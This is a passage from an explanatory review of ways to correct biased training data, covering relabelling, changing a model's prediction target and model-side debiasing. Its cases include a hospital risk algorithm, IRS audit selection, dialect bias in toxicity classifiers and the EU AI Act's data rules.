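Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models of their own on two thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The models differed only in the quantity they predicted. "Avoidable" costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays. The figures describe the 3% of patients with the highest predicted risk under each model.

| Quantity predicted | Share of all costs (%) | Share of avoidable costs (%) | Share of active chronic conditions (%) | Black patients in the group (%) |
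|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5 | 18.7 | 10.5 | 14.1 |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2 | 21.5 | 13.0 | 21.0 |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1 | 18.2 | 14.8 | 26.7 |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. The new group accounted for less of the hospital's total spending but almost as much of its avoidable spending, so the loss was small for a programme that works mainly by preventing emergencies.

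Doctors made many of the hospital's enrolment decisions, but this existing safeguard did little to raise the share of Black patients enrolled. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from each band of scores. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health in each band would have raised the share to 26.9%.

The team also contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. The manufacturer counted 48,772 more active chronic conditions in Black patients than in white patients with the same scores. Together they replaced future cost with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, keeping the same training process and the same predictors, which still excluded race. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

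A large drop was to be expected, because the new index partly predicted health and the researchers measured the bias in terms of chronic conditions. Diagnoses are also an imperfect record of illness. Black patients in the hospital sample made fewer outpatient visits than white patients (4.31 a year against 4.94), so doctors may have missed more of their conditions. If so, the original bias was larger than published, and the new index still understates Black patients' needs.

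Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that label biases are fixable and that new ways of fitting the model are "not required", though they didn't test any. Their results show that changing the target was enough to remove most of the measured bias, but not whether a model-side method could have done the same.

### A wrong label and a wrongly chosen target

As far as anyone knows, the hospital's spending figures were correct, but the developers had chosen the wrong quantity to predict. In the Twitter datasets, it was reasonable to ask whether a tweet was toxic, but annotators often gave the wrong answer.

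Some researchers use "label bias" for both problems. *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) applies the term when a label stands in for something hard to measure and the relationship between the two differs by group. Both a medical bill used as a label and a crowdworker's label of "offensive" fit that definition.

Correcting wrong labels, however, changes only some entries in a column, and a reviewer can check each change, whereas replacing the target changes the whole column. An audit of the hospital's bills would have found nothing to correct, so the decision depended on what the programme was for.

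Changing the target also requires data on the new one. The hospital already had diagnoses and lab results on file, but a moderation dataset usually has no separate record of whether each tweet was really offensive, so someone has to create one.

The hospital case is therefore strong evidence that a model's prediction target can be the source of harm, and that changing the target can remove most of that harm without a new training method. It is much weaker evidence for relabelling in the strict sense, where people or algorithms must find the wrong entries among otherwise sound labels.

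Mhasawade and colleagues add a theoretical reason to fix the target first. They show that making a model fairer with respect to a biased proxy can make it less fair with respect to the real outcome. For example, two equally ill patients, one white and one Black, might cost $7,000 and $5,200 respectively (invented figures, with a gap close to the real one). A model that can't tell them apart might predict $6,800 for both, which ranks them correctly by need. An engineer who notices that the model overestimates Black patients' costs might fit a separate model for each group. The predictions would then be $7,000 and $5,200, which would improve every measure based on cost but rank the Black patient below the equally ill white patient.

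### Changing the target or constraining the model

The closest thing to a direct comparison on one task comes from US tax collection. In *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022) worked with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) on choosing which tax returns to audit. They used about 71,900 returns filed between 2010 and 2014, which the IRS had sampled at random within strata and audited line by line. Top earners underreported most often and by the largest average amount. But the researchers found a different pattern when they trained a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) to predict whether someone had understated their tax by more than $200. The people it selected for audit were almost all on lower-middle and middle incomes, and none were in the top fifth.

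The team tried two kinds of remedy, keeping the audit rate at 0.644% of taxpayers. The first kept the yes-or-no target and imposed fairness constraints across income groups, while the second dropped the constraints and predicted the *amount* each person had underreported. The table compares the results with an ideal list of the taxpayers who had actually underreported the most.

| Random forest predicts | Constraint | Revenue ($ billion) | Audits that found nothing substantial (%) | Overlap with the ideal list (%) |
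|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether tax is understated | None | 3.05 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Whether tax is understated | Demographic parity | 2.75 | 8.0 | 8 |
| Whether tax is understated | Equal true positive rates | 0.69 | 12.4 | 4 |
| Whether tax is understated | Equal true and false positive rates | 0.53 | 13.6 | 4 |
| Whether tax is understated | Audit rate never falls as income rises | 3.00 | 4.0 | 1 |
| Amount understated | None | 10.22 | 23.3 | 23 |

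Changing the target more than tripled revenue and moved audits towards high earners, roughly matching the pattern of the ideal list. But nearly one in four audits then fell on people who had done little or nothing wrong, compared with one in 29 under the original model.

The comparison somewhat favoured the model trained to predict amounts, because the ideal list ranks people by the amount they underreported. The first three constraints also acted on the model's predictions during training, but the team then audited only the very highest scores, where the constraints no longer held. So even the demographic parity model audited income groups at different rates. The last constraint acted directly on the audit list and cost only $50 million in revenue, but it met its requirement by auditing everyone from the fourth income decile upwards at the same rate, which is far from the ideal pattern.

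In *Multi-Target Multiplicity*, Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023) returned to the hospital problem, using the synthetic dataset that Obermeyer's team had released. They measured the share of patients whose selection would depend on which of several almost equally accurate models the hospital used. The share was slightly over 2% for models predicting total cost and just over 1% for models predicting chronic conditions. It was nearly 5% when they instead varied the weight given to total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions.

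An engineer who wants to debias a model without losing accuracy has to choose among those almost equally accurate models. On this dataset, that choice allows less change than the choice of target does. But Watson-Daniels and colleagues used simple linear models and didn't test fairness constraints, which can allow some loss of accuracy.

Two studies from 2026 show how adjusting a model's outputs can go wrong. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) reports eight evaluations of ThresholdOptimizer, a tool that sets a separate cut-off for each group. In one, the tool widened a small gap between the groups' rates of positive decisions, from 0.9 percentage points to 3.1. Where the initial gap was large, the tool narrowed it in 13 of 14 cases once the analysis left out very small groups. These results are a reason to measure the gap before and after using the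 tool.

*Fairness Theatre* (2026) examined systems that warn university advisers about struggling students. Meeting an equal opportunity constraint for gender meant classing many more struggling students as "on track", so they never appeared on the advisers' screens. Another method was built on the assumption that the smaller group is disadvantaged. International students were the smaller group, so the method raised their rate of positive predictions from 91.6% to 95.6%, although the rate for domestic students had been 75.6%. A relabelling algorithm built on the same assumption would make the same mistake, but it would leave a list of changed labels that someone could check.

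### What the EU AI Act asks of training data

European law will soon require some developers to maintain the quality of their labels, whether or not they debias their models. Article 10 of the AI Act, as amended, requires the training, validation and testing data for "high-risk" systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and "to the best extent possible, free of errors" for the system's intended purpose (European Commission, *Article 10*).

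Developers must also have suitable practices for annotating, labelling and cleaning data, and for examining it for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination or harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. They must take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate these biases. Another clause covers assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". This clause applies to the hospital's mistake, which a search for wrong entries would have missed.

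Article 10 doesn't mention relabelling, and a developer could argue that reweighting the data is an appropriate measure against bias. But the article also covers test data, and debiasing the model doesn't correct errors there.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set new dates for Article 10. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring and credit scoring but not ordinary content moderation. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. Systems on the market before the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

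The same regulation widens an exception that lets developers process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The wider exception helps with both relabelling the data and debiasing the model, since both usually require knowing which group people belong to at some stage.

### What correction costs

The usual objection to correcting labels is that it is expensive. Systematic figures are hard to find, but the known cases suggest that the cost varies greatly depending on what information has already been recorded.

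For the hospital algorithm, the better target was already in the patients' files, and the manufacturer kept its predictors and training process. Changing the label mainly required expertise. Obermeyer and colleagues write that it takes a deep understanding of the field, the ability to find and extract the right data, and the capacity to keep experimenting. They helped the manufacturer for free, so what it spent is a poor guide to what another company would pay.

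Correcting individual entries takes more labour, but a team doesn't have to relabel the whole dataset. Zhou and colleagues' collection had 86,000 tweets, of which 8,260 were in African American English (AAE) and labelled toxic. Getting five new judgements on each of those would take 41,300 judgements, about a tenth of the number needed to relabel everything. At an assumed 15 seconds per judgement, that is roughly 170 hours. The annotators would have to know the dialect, so they may be harder to recruit and should probably be paid more. Relabelling only these tweets would also miss any AAE tweets that the original annotators wrongly marked as harmless.

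The IRS needed no new data to change the target, because the same audits supplied both the yes-or-no answer and the amount. The larger cost came after training. High earners' audits are more expensive, and acting on the amount model's predictions would have cost $0.50 billion a year instead of $0.08 billion. The extra revenue easily covered this at the same number of audits, but not with a fixed budget of $125 million, about what the IRS was spending. Black and colleagues found that auditing the highest predictions until the money ran out brought in $2.2 billion with the amount model and $3.7 billion with the original one. Choosing audits by return per dollar put the amount model ahead again, at $21.1 billion against $19.0 billion, but then nearly all the audits under both models were of people on low incomes.

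## The case for changing the model

The tax results also point to a limit of better labels. Even with a more suitable target, who gets audited depends on how the IRS uses the model's predictions.

*Fuck the Algorithm* (Stinson, 2022) argues that a procedure can itself be a source of bias, though many AI researchers would still blame the data first. It recounts an exchange from June 2020, when an image circulated on Twitter in which a photo-sharpening tool had turned a blurred picture of Barack Obama into a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, replied that "ML systems are biased when data is biased", and that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African.

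One of Stinson's examples involves no machine learning. In 2020 Toronto-area school boards assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order, then fell behind in hiring teachers. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, the great majority of them Chinese-Canadian, waited two extra weeks for lessons to start. Every name on the list was correct, so the boards could have made the process fairer by drawing lots, but not by cleaning the data.

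### What data correction can't reach

Sara Hooker (2021), in *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"*, argues for changing the model in machine learning. Real data are messy, and designers can't foresee every feature that will cause harm. Hooker adds that data fixes such as resampling and reweighting require developers to know in advance which sensitive features matter, and to have labels for those features and all their proxies. Some model designs also do less harm than others on the same data, and switching to one can be easier than collecting comprehensive new data.

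The objection that data-side methods need sensitive features to be recorded also applies to many model-side methods, including adversarial training and separate cut-offs for each group. Annotators who know African American English (AAE) could relabel a whole dataset without a record of those features. The stronger part of Hooker's argument is that training and decision rules can add harm of their own.

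The invented example of 1,000 tweets containing "his ass" shows one way this happens. The model learned a probability of 0.8, so with a cut-off of 0.5 it flags all 1,000, including the 200 that the annotators had labelled harmless. Xia and colleagues make a similar point about real classifiers. They measure the false positive rate (FPR) against biased annotators' labels, so every false positive is a tweet that those annotators had labelled harmless, and a high rate on AAE suggests that the model has amplified their bias. They warn that some amplification might remain even with perfect labels.

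In the invented example, correct labels would lower the probability to 0.3. The model would stop flagging inoffensive tweets, but it would also miss the 300 offensive ones. It could tell the two kinds apart only by using context better.

### How privacy noise hurts a rare group

Some design choices harm a group even when every label is right. The best-measured case is differential privacy, which limits how much any one training example can affect a model, so that the model leaks little about the people in its data. A normal training step computes how each example would change the model's weights (the example's gradient) and applies the average. Differentially private training first shortens, or "clips", any gradient longer than a set limit, then adds random noise to the total.

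Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, tested this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They cut the number of "8"s in the training set from 5,851 to 500 and left the other digits alone, leaving 54,649 images. A model trained normally on these images recognised 97% of "8"s and 99% of "2"s, while one trained on them with clipping and noise recognised 77% of "8"s and 98% of "2"s.

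Each training batch of 256 images had two or three "8"s and about 28 of every other digit. Early in normal training, the average gradient for "8" had a length of 12, compared with less than 3 for the common digits, because the model still had a lot to learn about "8". The clipping limit was 1. If individual gradients were as long as those averages, clipping would keep a twelfth of an "8"'s gradient and at least a third of a common digit's. The added noise is equally strong for every batch, so it obscures two or three clipped gradients much more than it obscures 28. With clipping but no noise, accuracy on "8" fell only to 93%, so most of the damage came from combining the two.

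Relabelling couldn't have recovered those 20 points, because wrong labels weren't the problem. Collecting more "8"s probably would have, so the shortage of "8"s and the training method together caused the harm.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found the same pattern with dialect. They trained models to classify tweets as positive or negative, using 60,000 tweets in standard English and 1,000 in African American English (AAE), and privacy noise reduced accuracy much more on the AAE tweets. The test was rather artificial, though, because to speed up training they marked about 90% of the tweets with an emoji that revealed both the sentiment and the dialect.

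Compressing a model so that it needs less memory and computation can have a similar effect. According to *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, removing many of a network's weights or storing them less precisely barely changes overall accuracy but disproportionately hurts performance on rare kinds of example. Hooker also lists the length of training as a factor. In the digit experiment, normal training took about ten passes through the data to bring the gradients for "8" below 1, so a model stopped earlier would probably have done worse on the rare digit.

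These results refute the general claim that a model only reflects its data. They don't explain the bias that Zhou and colleagues measured, though, because the classifiers in that study used neither privacy noise nor compression.

### When the training data are out of reach

Relabelling also requires having the data. A forum that rents a moderation service gets a score for each post but never sees the examples the service was trained on. A company that downloads a finished model may not have them either, because developers can publish a model without its training set. Both can still change the cut-offs or add a second check on flagged posts, and the company can also train the model further on its own examples.

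Even people who have the data can't be sure how far relabelling will narrow the gap between groups until they have retrained the model. Zhou and colleagues' classifier, trained on relabelled data, still wrongly flagged 12.69% of harmless AAE tweets. With separate cut-offs, an engineer can choose the largest acceptable gap and then search for cut-offs that meet it, though the gap may be wider on new posts than on the data used to set the cut-offs.

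### Separate cut-offs against fairness training

Setting cut-offs after training looks crude, and hundreds of papers have tried to improve on it. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) tested whether the newer methods work better. They trained 11,000 models in 11 tests, mostly on US census survey data, to predict outcomes such as income, employment and health insurance for people in up to four racial groups. They used four ordinary types of model, two methods that alter the data and three that alter training, and tried each combination with 50 different settings.

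The rival approach was to take the single most accurate model, chosen without regard to fairness, and give each group its own cut-off. The cut-offs minimise errors subject to a limit *r*:

| P(positive decision, given group *a* and label *y*) − P(positive decision, given group *b* and label *y*) | ≤ *r*

This has to hold for every pair of groups and for both labels, so neither the false positive rate nor the true positive rate may differ between groups by more than *r*. In the invented moderation system with 300 posts, the false positive rates were 30% and 10%, and the system caught 80% of toxic posts in both dialects. Setting *r* to 0.05 would mean reducing the gap in false positive rates from 20 percentage points to at most five, while keeping the gap in true positive rates at five or less.

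Cruz and Hardt argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to this approach. Researchers usually required it to equalise error rates exactly, but allowed its rivals to leave a gap. The methods also started from different underlying models, so a newer method could win simply because its model was better. To separate the effect of the model from that of the method, they reset each fairness-trained model's cut-offs for accuracy alone, which shows how good its scores are before any constraint. They call this step "unprocessing".

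The single model with separate cut-offs matched or beat all the others, within the margin of error, on every dataset and at every level of *r*. It also took little computing time, whereas one popular training method took about ten times as long to fit as an ordinary model.

A theorem from 2016 helps explain the result. If a model's scores are close to the best possible estimates of each person's probability, then choosing cut-offs is close to the best possible way to equalise error rates. In that case, fairness training can't add much unless it produces better scores. This happened on three of the five main datasets, where the most accurate scores came from a model that had used a fairness method.

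The study is weak evidence against relabelling. Neither of its two data methods changes any labels. One converts the data into a new representation, and the other removes correlations with group membership. Cruz and Hardt also measured errors against the recorded labels, so where those labels are biased, equal error rates may not mean equal treatment. They tested only tabular data and left text for future work. Group membership is harder to determine in text, since a moderation system has to infer a tweet's dialect, while a census form records a person's race.

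### Keeping dialect out of the decision

Researchers working on toxicity classifiers have mostly changed the training instead. Xia and colleagues used adversarial training on the two collections of tweets in which Sap and colleagues had found bias. They trained an ordinary classifier first, then alternated between training the adversary, the second model that tries to detect AAE, and training the classifier to minimise

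0.05 × (error on toxicity) + 0.95 × (penalty when the adversary's answer is far from 50–50)

On Founta and colleagues' dataset, the false positive rate for abusive language in African American English (AAE) tweets fell from 20.94% to 17.69%, and overall accuracy fell by less than a percentage point. On another 20,000 AAE tweets, which Xia and colleagues assumed were all harmless, the rate fell from 16.44% to 14.29%.

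On the smaller collection, the false positive rate rose from 38.27% to 42.59%. Xia and colleagues blame the test set, which had only 49 harmless AAE tweets, but that can't be the whole explanation because the rate also rose on the 20,000 extra tweets, from 23.68% to 24.34%. Annotators had marked 97% of the AAE tweets in the smaller collection as toxic, so the classifier had very few examples of harmless AAE to learn from. The method also never removed dialect information completely. The adversary's accuracy at predicting dialect fell by ten points at most, and attempts to lower it further ruined the classifier's accuracy on toxicity.

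Reweighting can work without dialect labels. Mozafari, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2020), in *Hate Speech Detection and Racial Bias Mitigation in Social Media*, looked for two-word phrases that occur mostly under one label, then gave more weight to tweets that break the pattern. Suppose a phrase appears in ten tweets, eight marked offensive and two marked harmless. If each harmless tweet counts four times, the two labels balance at eight each, and the phrase no longer predicts the label. Any wrong labels stay in the data, but the right ones count for more. An optimiser finds the weights that best balance all the phrases at once, and training multiplies each tweet's error by its weight.

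Mozafari and colleagues trained the language model BERT on two datasets and ran it on 10,000 AAE tweets and 10,000 white-aligned ones. With the first dataset, debiasing lowered the average probability of "offensive" from 36% to 19.3% for AAE tweets and from 14.3% to 10.6% for white-aligned ones, which cut the ratio between them from 2.5 to 1.8. F1 also fell from 91 to 86, though the test labels had the same biases as the training labels.

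With the second dataset, which has labels for racism and sexism, the ratio fell from 10.6 to 3.7 for racism and from 2.9 to 2.6 for sexism. The drop in the sexism ratio was no improvement for AAE speakers. The average probability of sexism for white-aligned tweets rose from 5.5% to 9.2%, which implies that the figure for AAE tweets rose from 16.2% to about 23.6%.

Chuang and colleagues controlled which words the classifier could use. Their invariant rationalization method has a selector, which picks out some of the words in a tweet, and two predictors. One predictor gets only the selected words, and the other also gets the tweet's dialect. If knowing the dialect improves the prediction, training penalises the selector. For example, if annotators marked "ass" as toxic mainly in AAE tweets, dialect would help predict the label, and the selector would learn to leave "ass" out.

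One harmless test tweet began "Shits crazy but bet they'll blame us". An ordinary classifier flagged it as toxic. The selector left out "Shits" and kept "blame", and the new classifier did not flag the tweet.

Chuang and colleagues used the same tweets as Zhou and colleagues, with a smaller version of the same language model. Debiasing with dialect lowered the false positive rate (FPR) on tweets in African American English (AAE) from 16.9% to 14.0%, while F1 fell from 91.7 to 91.0. The FPR on harmless tweets that mention groups in neutral terms fell from 8.4% to 3.4%. But a second version, which used lists of trigger words instead of dialect, raised the FPR on AAE to 19.6%, so countering one bias can worsen another. The improvements may also be partly due to how the team chose the final models. Among saved versions with an acceptable F1, they took the one with the lowest FPR on validation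 data, a step they describe only for the debiased models.

### Teaching the model the dialect

Two other teams gave the classifier more information about dialect instead of hiding it. *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework* (Halevy, Harris and colleagues, 2021) adds a specialist classifier for AAE to a general one. The general classifier checks every tweet first. If it flags one that a dialect model identifies as AAE, the specialist makes the final decision, so it can remove a flag but not add one. The team built the specialist by further training BERT on unlabelled tweets by African American authors, then on the AAE tweets in the toxicity data. In principle, a user could attach such a specialist to a rented classifier.

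On Founta and colleagues' collection, the specialist cut the false positive rate on African American English (AAE) from 22.9% to 18.3% and left overall accuracy at 94.3%. However, the test set contained only 117 AAE tweets, 17 of them labelled harmless, so the improvement amounts to less than one tweet, averaged over ten training runs.

The team also tried MinDiff, which penalises differences between the scores of the two dialect groups. Its F1 on the same collection averaged 0.43 with a standard deviation of 0.45, so it must have failed almost completely in some runs. The ordinary classifier scored a steady 0.90.

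Halevy and colleagues then read the 17 AAE tweets that their system had misclassified in one run, and judged that the original annotators had mislabelled six of them. The standard scores therefore understate the system's performance. Even so, the team concludes that debiasing the model can't fully correct for biased data, and that relabelling the dataset or building a less biased one is essential.

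In *Disentangling Dialect from Social Bias via Multitask Learning to Improve Fairness*, Spliethöver, Menon and Wachsmuth (2024) trained one model on several related tasks. A shared network processes each post, and separate outputs classify whether it is offensive, intentionally so, lewd, aimed at a group, written by a member of that group, or written in AAE. Xia and colleagues had tried to remove dialect from the model's internal representation. Spliethöver and colleagues instead trained their model to represent dialect well, hoping it would then confuse dialect with offence less often.

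Spliethöver and colleagues used about 45,000 posts from online communities and labelled their dialect with a classifier they built. A model trained only to detect offensive posts wrongly flagged 37.2% of harmless AAE posts and 19.0% of other harmless posts. Adding the dialect task lowered the rate on AAE to 35.4%. Training on the five judgements without dialect lowered it to 33.1%, and adding dialect to those five raised it to 35.3%. So most of the benefit came from learning related judgements. Even the best version wrongly flagged about a third of harmless AAE posts, although some of those errors may be the annotators', because the team took the original labels as correct.

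### Comparison with the 2021 baselines

The table shows the results that the teams reported as false positive rates. It includes relabelling and the two strongest points of comparison from Zhou and colleagues. It omits Mozafari and colleagues' method because they reported average probabilities.

| Method | Training data | FPR on AAE before (%) | FPR on AAE after (%) | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
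| Adversarial training (Xia and colleagues) | Founta | 20.9 | 17.7 | −16% |
| Adversarial training (Xia and colleagues) | Smaller Twitter collection | 38.3 | 42.6 | +11% |
| AAE specialist (Halevy and colleagues) | Founta | 22.9 | 18.3 | −20% |
| Invariant rationalization (Chuang and colleagues) | Founta | 16.9 | 14.0 | −17% |
| Multitask learning without dialect (Spliethöver and colleagues) | Online communities | 37.2 | 33.1 | −11% |
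| Learned-Mixin | Founta | 16.8 | 16.1 | −5% |
| DataMaps-Hard (filtering) | Founta | 16.8 | 13.7 | −19% |
| Relabelling | Founta | 16.8 | 12.7 | −25% |

Only invariant rationalization allows a fairly direct comparison with the 2021 results, since it used the same tweets. On dialect, it clearly beat Learned-Mixin, finished just behind DataMaps-Hard and did worse than relabelling, as Chuang and colleagues acknowledge. On swearwords, its FPR was 57.9%, lower than with any of the filters, but Learned-Mixin had reached 43.7% with a much larger loss of accuracy.

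The other methods have no such comparison. Xia's and Mozafari's teams published before Zhou's team tried relabelling, and the two later teams didn't test it. The other methods' percentages in the last column are only a rough guide, because they come from different classifiers and test tweets, and sometimes from different definitions of toxicity. Even so, several of these methods achieved three or four times Learned-Mixin's relative reduction, though none matched relabelling's.

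Since 2025, some of the work on dialect has moved to newer kinds of system, such as the image-generator filters that Kim and colleagues studied and language models that rewrite AAE as standard English. For toxicity classifiers, the most promising experiment may be to apply Chuang and colleagues' method to relabelled data. They suggested this in 2021 and expected the combination to work better than either remedy alone, but they didn't try it.

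## Are the labels where the bias lies?

Relabelling can correct only the bias that wrong labels caused, so a team choosing a remedy needs to know how much of its model's bias comes from the labels. Teams can rarely measure this in a real dataset, because nobody knows for certain which labels are correct. Several research groups have therefore taken an existing dataset, added a known bias to the training data and measured its effect on the model.

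### Adding known biases to seven datasets

In *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) did this with seven datasets that are popular in fairness research. Five are tables of people or places, such as Adult, which uses 1994 US census records to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. The other two hold chest X-rays and photographs of skin conditions. The team changed only the data used to train and tune the models, and tested every model on an untouched part of the original dataset. They repeated each experiment ten times.

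They created label bias by flipping some of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative at random. "Positive" here means the more useful outcome for the person, such as a high income or a diagnosis that leads to treatment. They created underrepresentation by deleting some of the group's examples at random. They then measured the equal-opportunity gap, here the advantaged group's true positive rate minus the disadvantaged group's.

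With the original Adult data, a simple logistic regression model recognised 61% of high-earning men and 53% of high-earning women, a gap of 8 percentage points. Flipping 20% of women's positive labels to negative raised the gap to 21 points. Flipping all of them raised it to 55 points, and the model recognised only 5% of high-earning women. Deleting 80% of the women left the gap almost unchanged at 9 points, and deleting every woman raised it to 21 points.

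So mislabelling a fifth of the high-earning women did as much damage as leaving women out altogether. Those flips changed roughly 0.7% of all the labels, because women are about a third of the Adult dataset and only 11% of them are high earners. That makes it less surprising that Zhou and colleagues found a quarter fewer false alarms after changing 1% of the labels.

The table gives the gap for every dataset. The last column shows how well another model could predict people's group from their other features, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

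| Dataset and disadvantaged group | Original data | 20% of positives flipped | All positives flipped | Group deleted | Strength of proxies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, women | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.93 |
| Adult, unmarried people | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.99 |
| Compas (reoffending), African Americans | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| Crime (violent crime rates), non-white communities | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.98 |
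| Folktables (employment), non-white people | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.68 |
| German (credit risk), people aged 25 or under | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.79 |
| Chest X-rays, women | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| Skin conditions, people with dark skin | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.89 |

Flipping all the positives widened the gap by a statistically significant amount in six of the eight rows. Deleting the group did so in only two, and it narrowed the gap between married and unmarried people. Ceccon and colleagues conclude that fairness research has overemphasised underrepresentation, though they warn against using this as an excuse to neglect inclusion.

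That conclusion fits what Kim and colleagues found with dialect prompts, where having some examples of a group mattered far more than having many.

Ceccon and colleagues also suggest that when a group's labels are slightly biased, it may be better to leave the group out of training, but the evidence for this is weaker. When a fifth of the positive labels were flipped, leaving the group out gave a smaller gap in six of the eight rows, but most of the differences were well within the variation between runs. On Adult, leaving out women changed the gap by only 0.01.

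### Why a small gap can hide a lot of damage

The models did not have the group column as an input, so they could treat women differently only through proxies. This is why label bias caused the widest gaps where proxies were strongest. In Adult and Folktables, when the team removed the features that most revealed gender one at a time, flipping the same share of labels widened the gap less with each removal.

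Flipping labels barely changed the bias on Folktables, and weak proxies are only part of the reason. Non-white people make up 11% of that dataset, so flipping all of their positive labels changes only about a tenth of the positives. The flips still harmed both groups. The share of employed people whom the model correctly identified fell from 83% to 75% for white people and from 79% to 66% for non-white people.

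Compas is a more extreme case. When all of African Americans' positive labels were flipped, the share of non-reoffenders the model recognised fell from 68% to 7% for African Americans and from 85% to 22% for white defendants. The gap between the groups shrank slightly, from 17 to 15 percentage points. Another model, a support vector classifier, recognised no non-reoffenders in either group, so its gap was zero and it would count as perfectly fair by that measure alone.

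### What the "unbiased" test data leave out

Ceccon and colleagues tested their models on data they call unbiased, by which they mean only random samples of the original dataset. The labels in that dataset may also be biased. *Exploration of Potential New Benchmark for Fairness Evaluation in Europe* (Legast, Koutsoviti-Koumeri and colleagues, 2024) lists known faults in three of the most popular fairness datasets, including label bias in Compas and a coding mistake in German credit that makes people's sex impossible to recover.

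The experiments therefore show what extra label bias does to a model, but they can't show how much of the original gap of 0.33 in Crime, for example, came from labels that were already wrong. Random flips also only roughly imitate annotators' mistakes, which cluster around particular words and phrases.

### A measure that needs no clean labels

A team with only one set of labels can't run this kind of test on its own bias, so Ceccon and colleagues propose a measure that needs no trusted data. They call it the separation difference. A team trains an ordinary classifier on part of its dataset, scores the rest, and calculates how often a random positive example outranks a random negative one. That frequency is known as the AUC. The separation difference is the average of two comparisons:

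- the AUC within the advantaged group, minus the AUC within the disadvantaged group
- the AUC for advantaged positives against disadvantaged negatives, minus the AUC for disadvantaged positives against advantaged negatives

Wrong labels mix up a group's positives and negatives, so the classifier should separate them less well and the measure should rise. As the team flipped more labels, the measure did rise on nearly every dataset, though it hardly moved on Compas. It stayed fairly flat when they deleted examples or strengthened the proxies instead.

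But the separation difference can also be high when every label is right. Suppose a set of correctly labelled loans in which 80% of high-income borrowers and 20% of low-income borrowers repay, whichever group they belong to, and in which 80% of group A and 20% of group B have high incomes. A model that scores people by income separates repayers from defaulters equally well within each group, with an AUC of 0.72. Across the groups, counting ties as half, a repayer from A outranks a defaulter from B 94% of the time, while a repayer from B outranks a defaulter from A 50% of the time. The within-group gap is 0 and the cross-group gap is 0.44, so the separation difference, which is their average, is 0.22.

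The measure could also miss real label bias. Consistent mistakes, such as marking "his ass" as offensive nearly every time, are easy to predict, so they may not lower the AUC. The first classifier that Sap and colleagues trained was more accurate on African American English (AAE) than on white-aligned English when judged by the biased labels. A low separation difference therefore doesn't show that the labels are unbiased, though a high one is a good reason to examine them.

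Ceccon and colleagues set no threshold for the measure, and they accept that it may be impossible to distinguish biased data from data that accurately record a difference between groups. The same problem arises in *Bias on Demand*, where Baumann, Castelnovo and colleagues (2023) built a generator of synthetic data with adjustable biases. Two of its settings lower a group's labels, one to represent poor measurement and the other to represent systemic bias in the past. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) points out that the two are mathematically equivalent in that model, so no statistic calculated from the generated data could distinguish them. The difference matters for relabelling because annotators can correct a badly measured outcome, but they may find nothing to correct in an accurate record of past unfairness.

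### One dataset, two diagnoses

A team can still use data to rule out some explanations if it first decides what a fair version of the data would look like. In *How to be fair?*, Favier, Calders and colleagues (2023) worked out how label bias and selection bias would each affect the data. Selection bias means that the examples in a dataset don't represent the population they came from. One of their invented datasets records how many men and women with each degree received a favourable label.

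| Degree | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | 0 of 10 | 0 of 20 |
| Master's | 24 of 32 (75%) | 4 of 8 (50%) |
| Doctorate | 21 of 21 (100%) | 6 of 9 (67%) |
| All | 45 of 63 (71%) | 10 of 37 (27%) |

Suppose that in a fair world, men and women with the same degree would have the same chance of a favourable label. Label bias would then explain the data exactly, because women's rate of favourable labels is two thirds of men's at every level, as it would be if someone had turned a third of women's favourable labels into unfavourable ones at random. Selection bias that depended only on sex and outcome would instead multiply women's *odds* by the same factor at every level, which doesn't fit the data. Women with a master's have a third of the men's odds (1 to 1 against 3 to 1), but no factor gives the women's odds for doctorates, because every man with a doctorate has a favourable label.

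Suppose instead that in a fair world, men and women would succeed equally often overall. No man with a bachelor's degree has a favourable label and every man with a doctorate has one, so random errors can't have affected the men's labels, and their true rate is 71%. Among women with doctorates, two thirds have favourable labels, so errors can have removed at most a third of women's favourable labels. Women's true rate is therefore at most 15 out of 37, or 41%, which is too low to match the men's. Label bias of this kind can't explain the gap, but selection bias can, and Favier and colleagues prove that it always can under this assumption.

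For the same 100 people, the remedy is therefore to correct the labels under one view of fairness and to find a better sample under the other. If the degrees hide real differences between the men and the women, as a third view holds, there may be nothing to correct.

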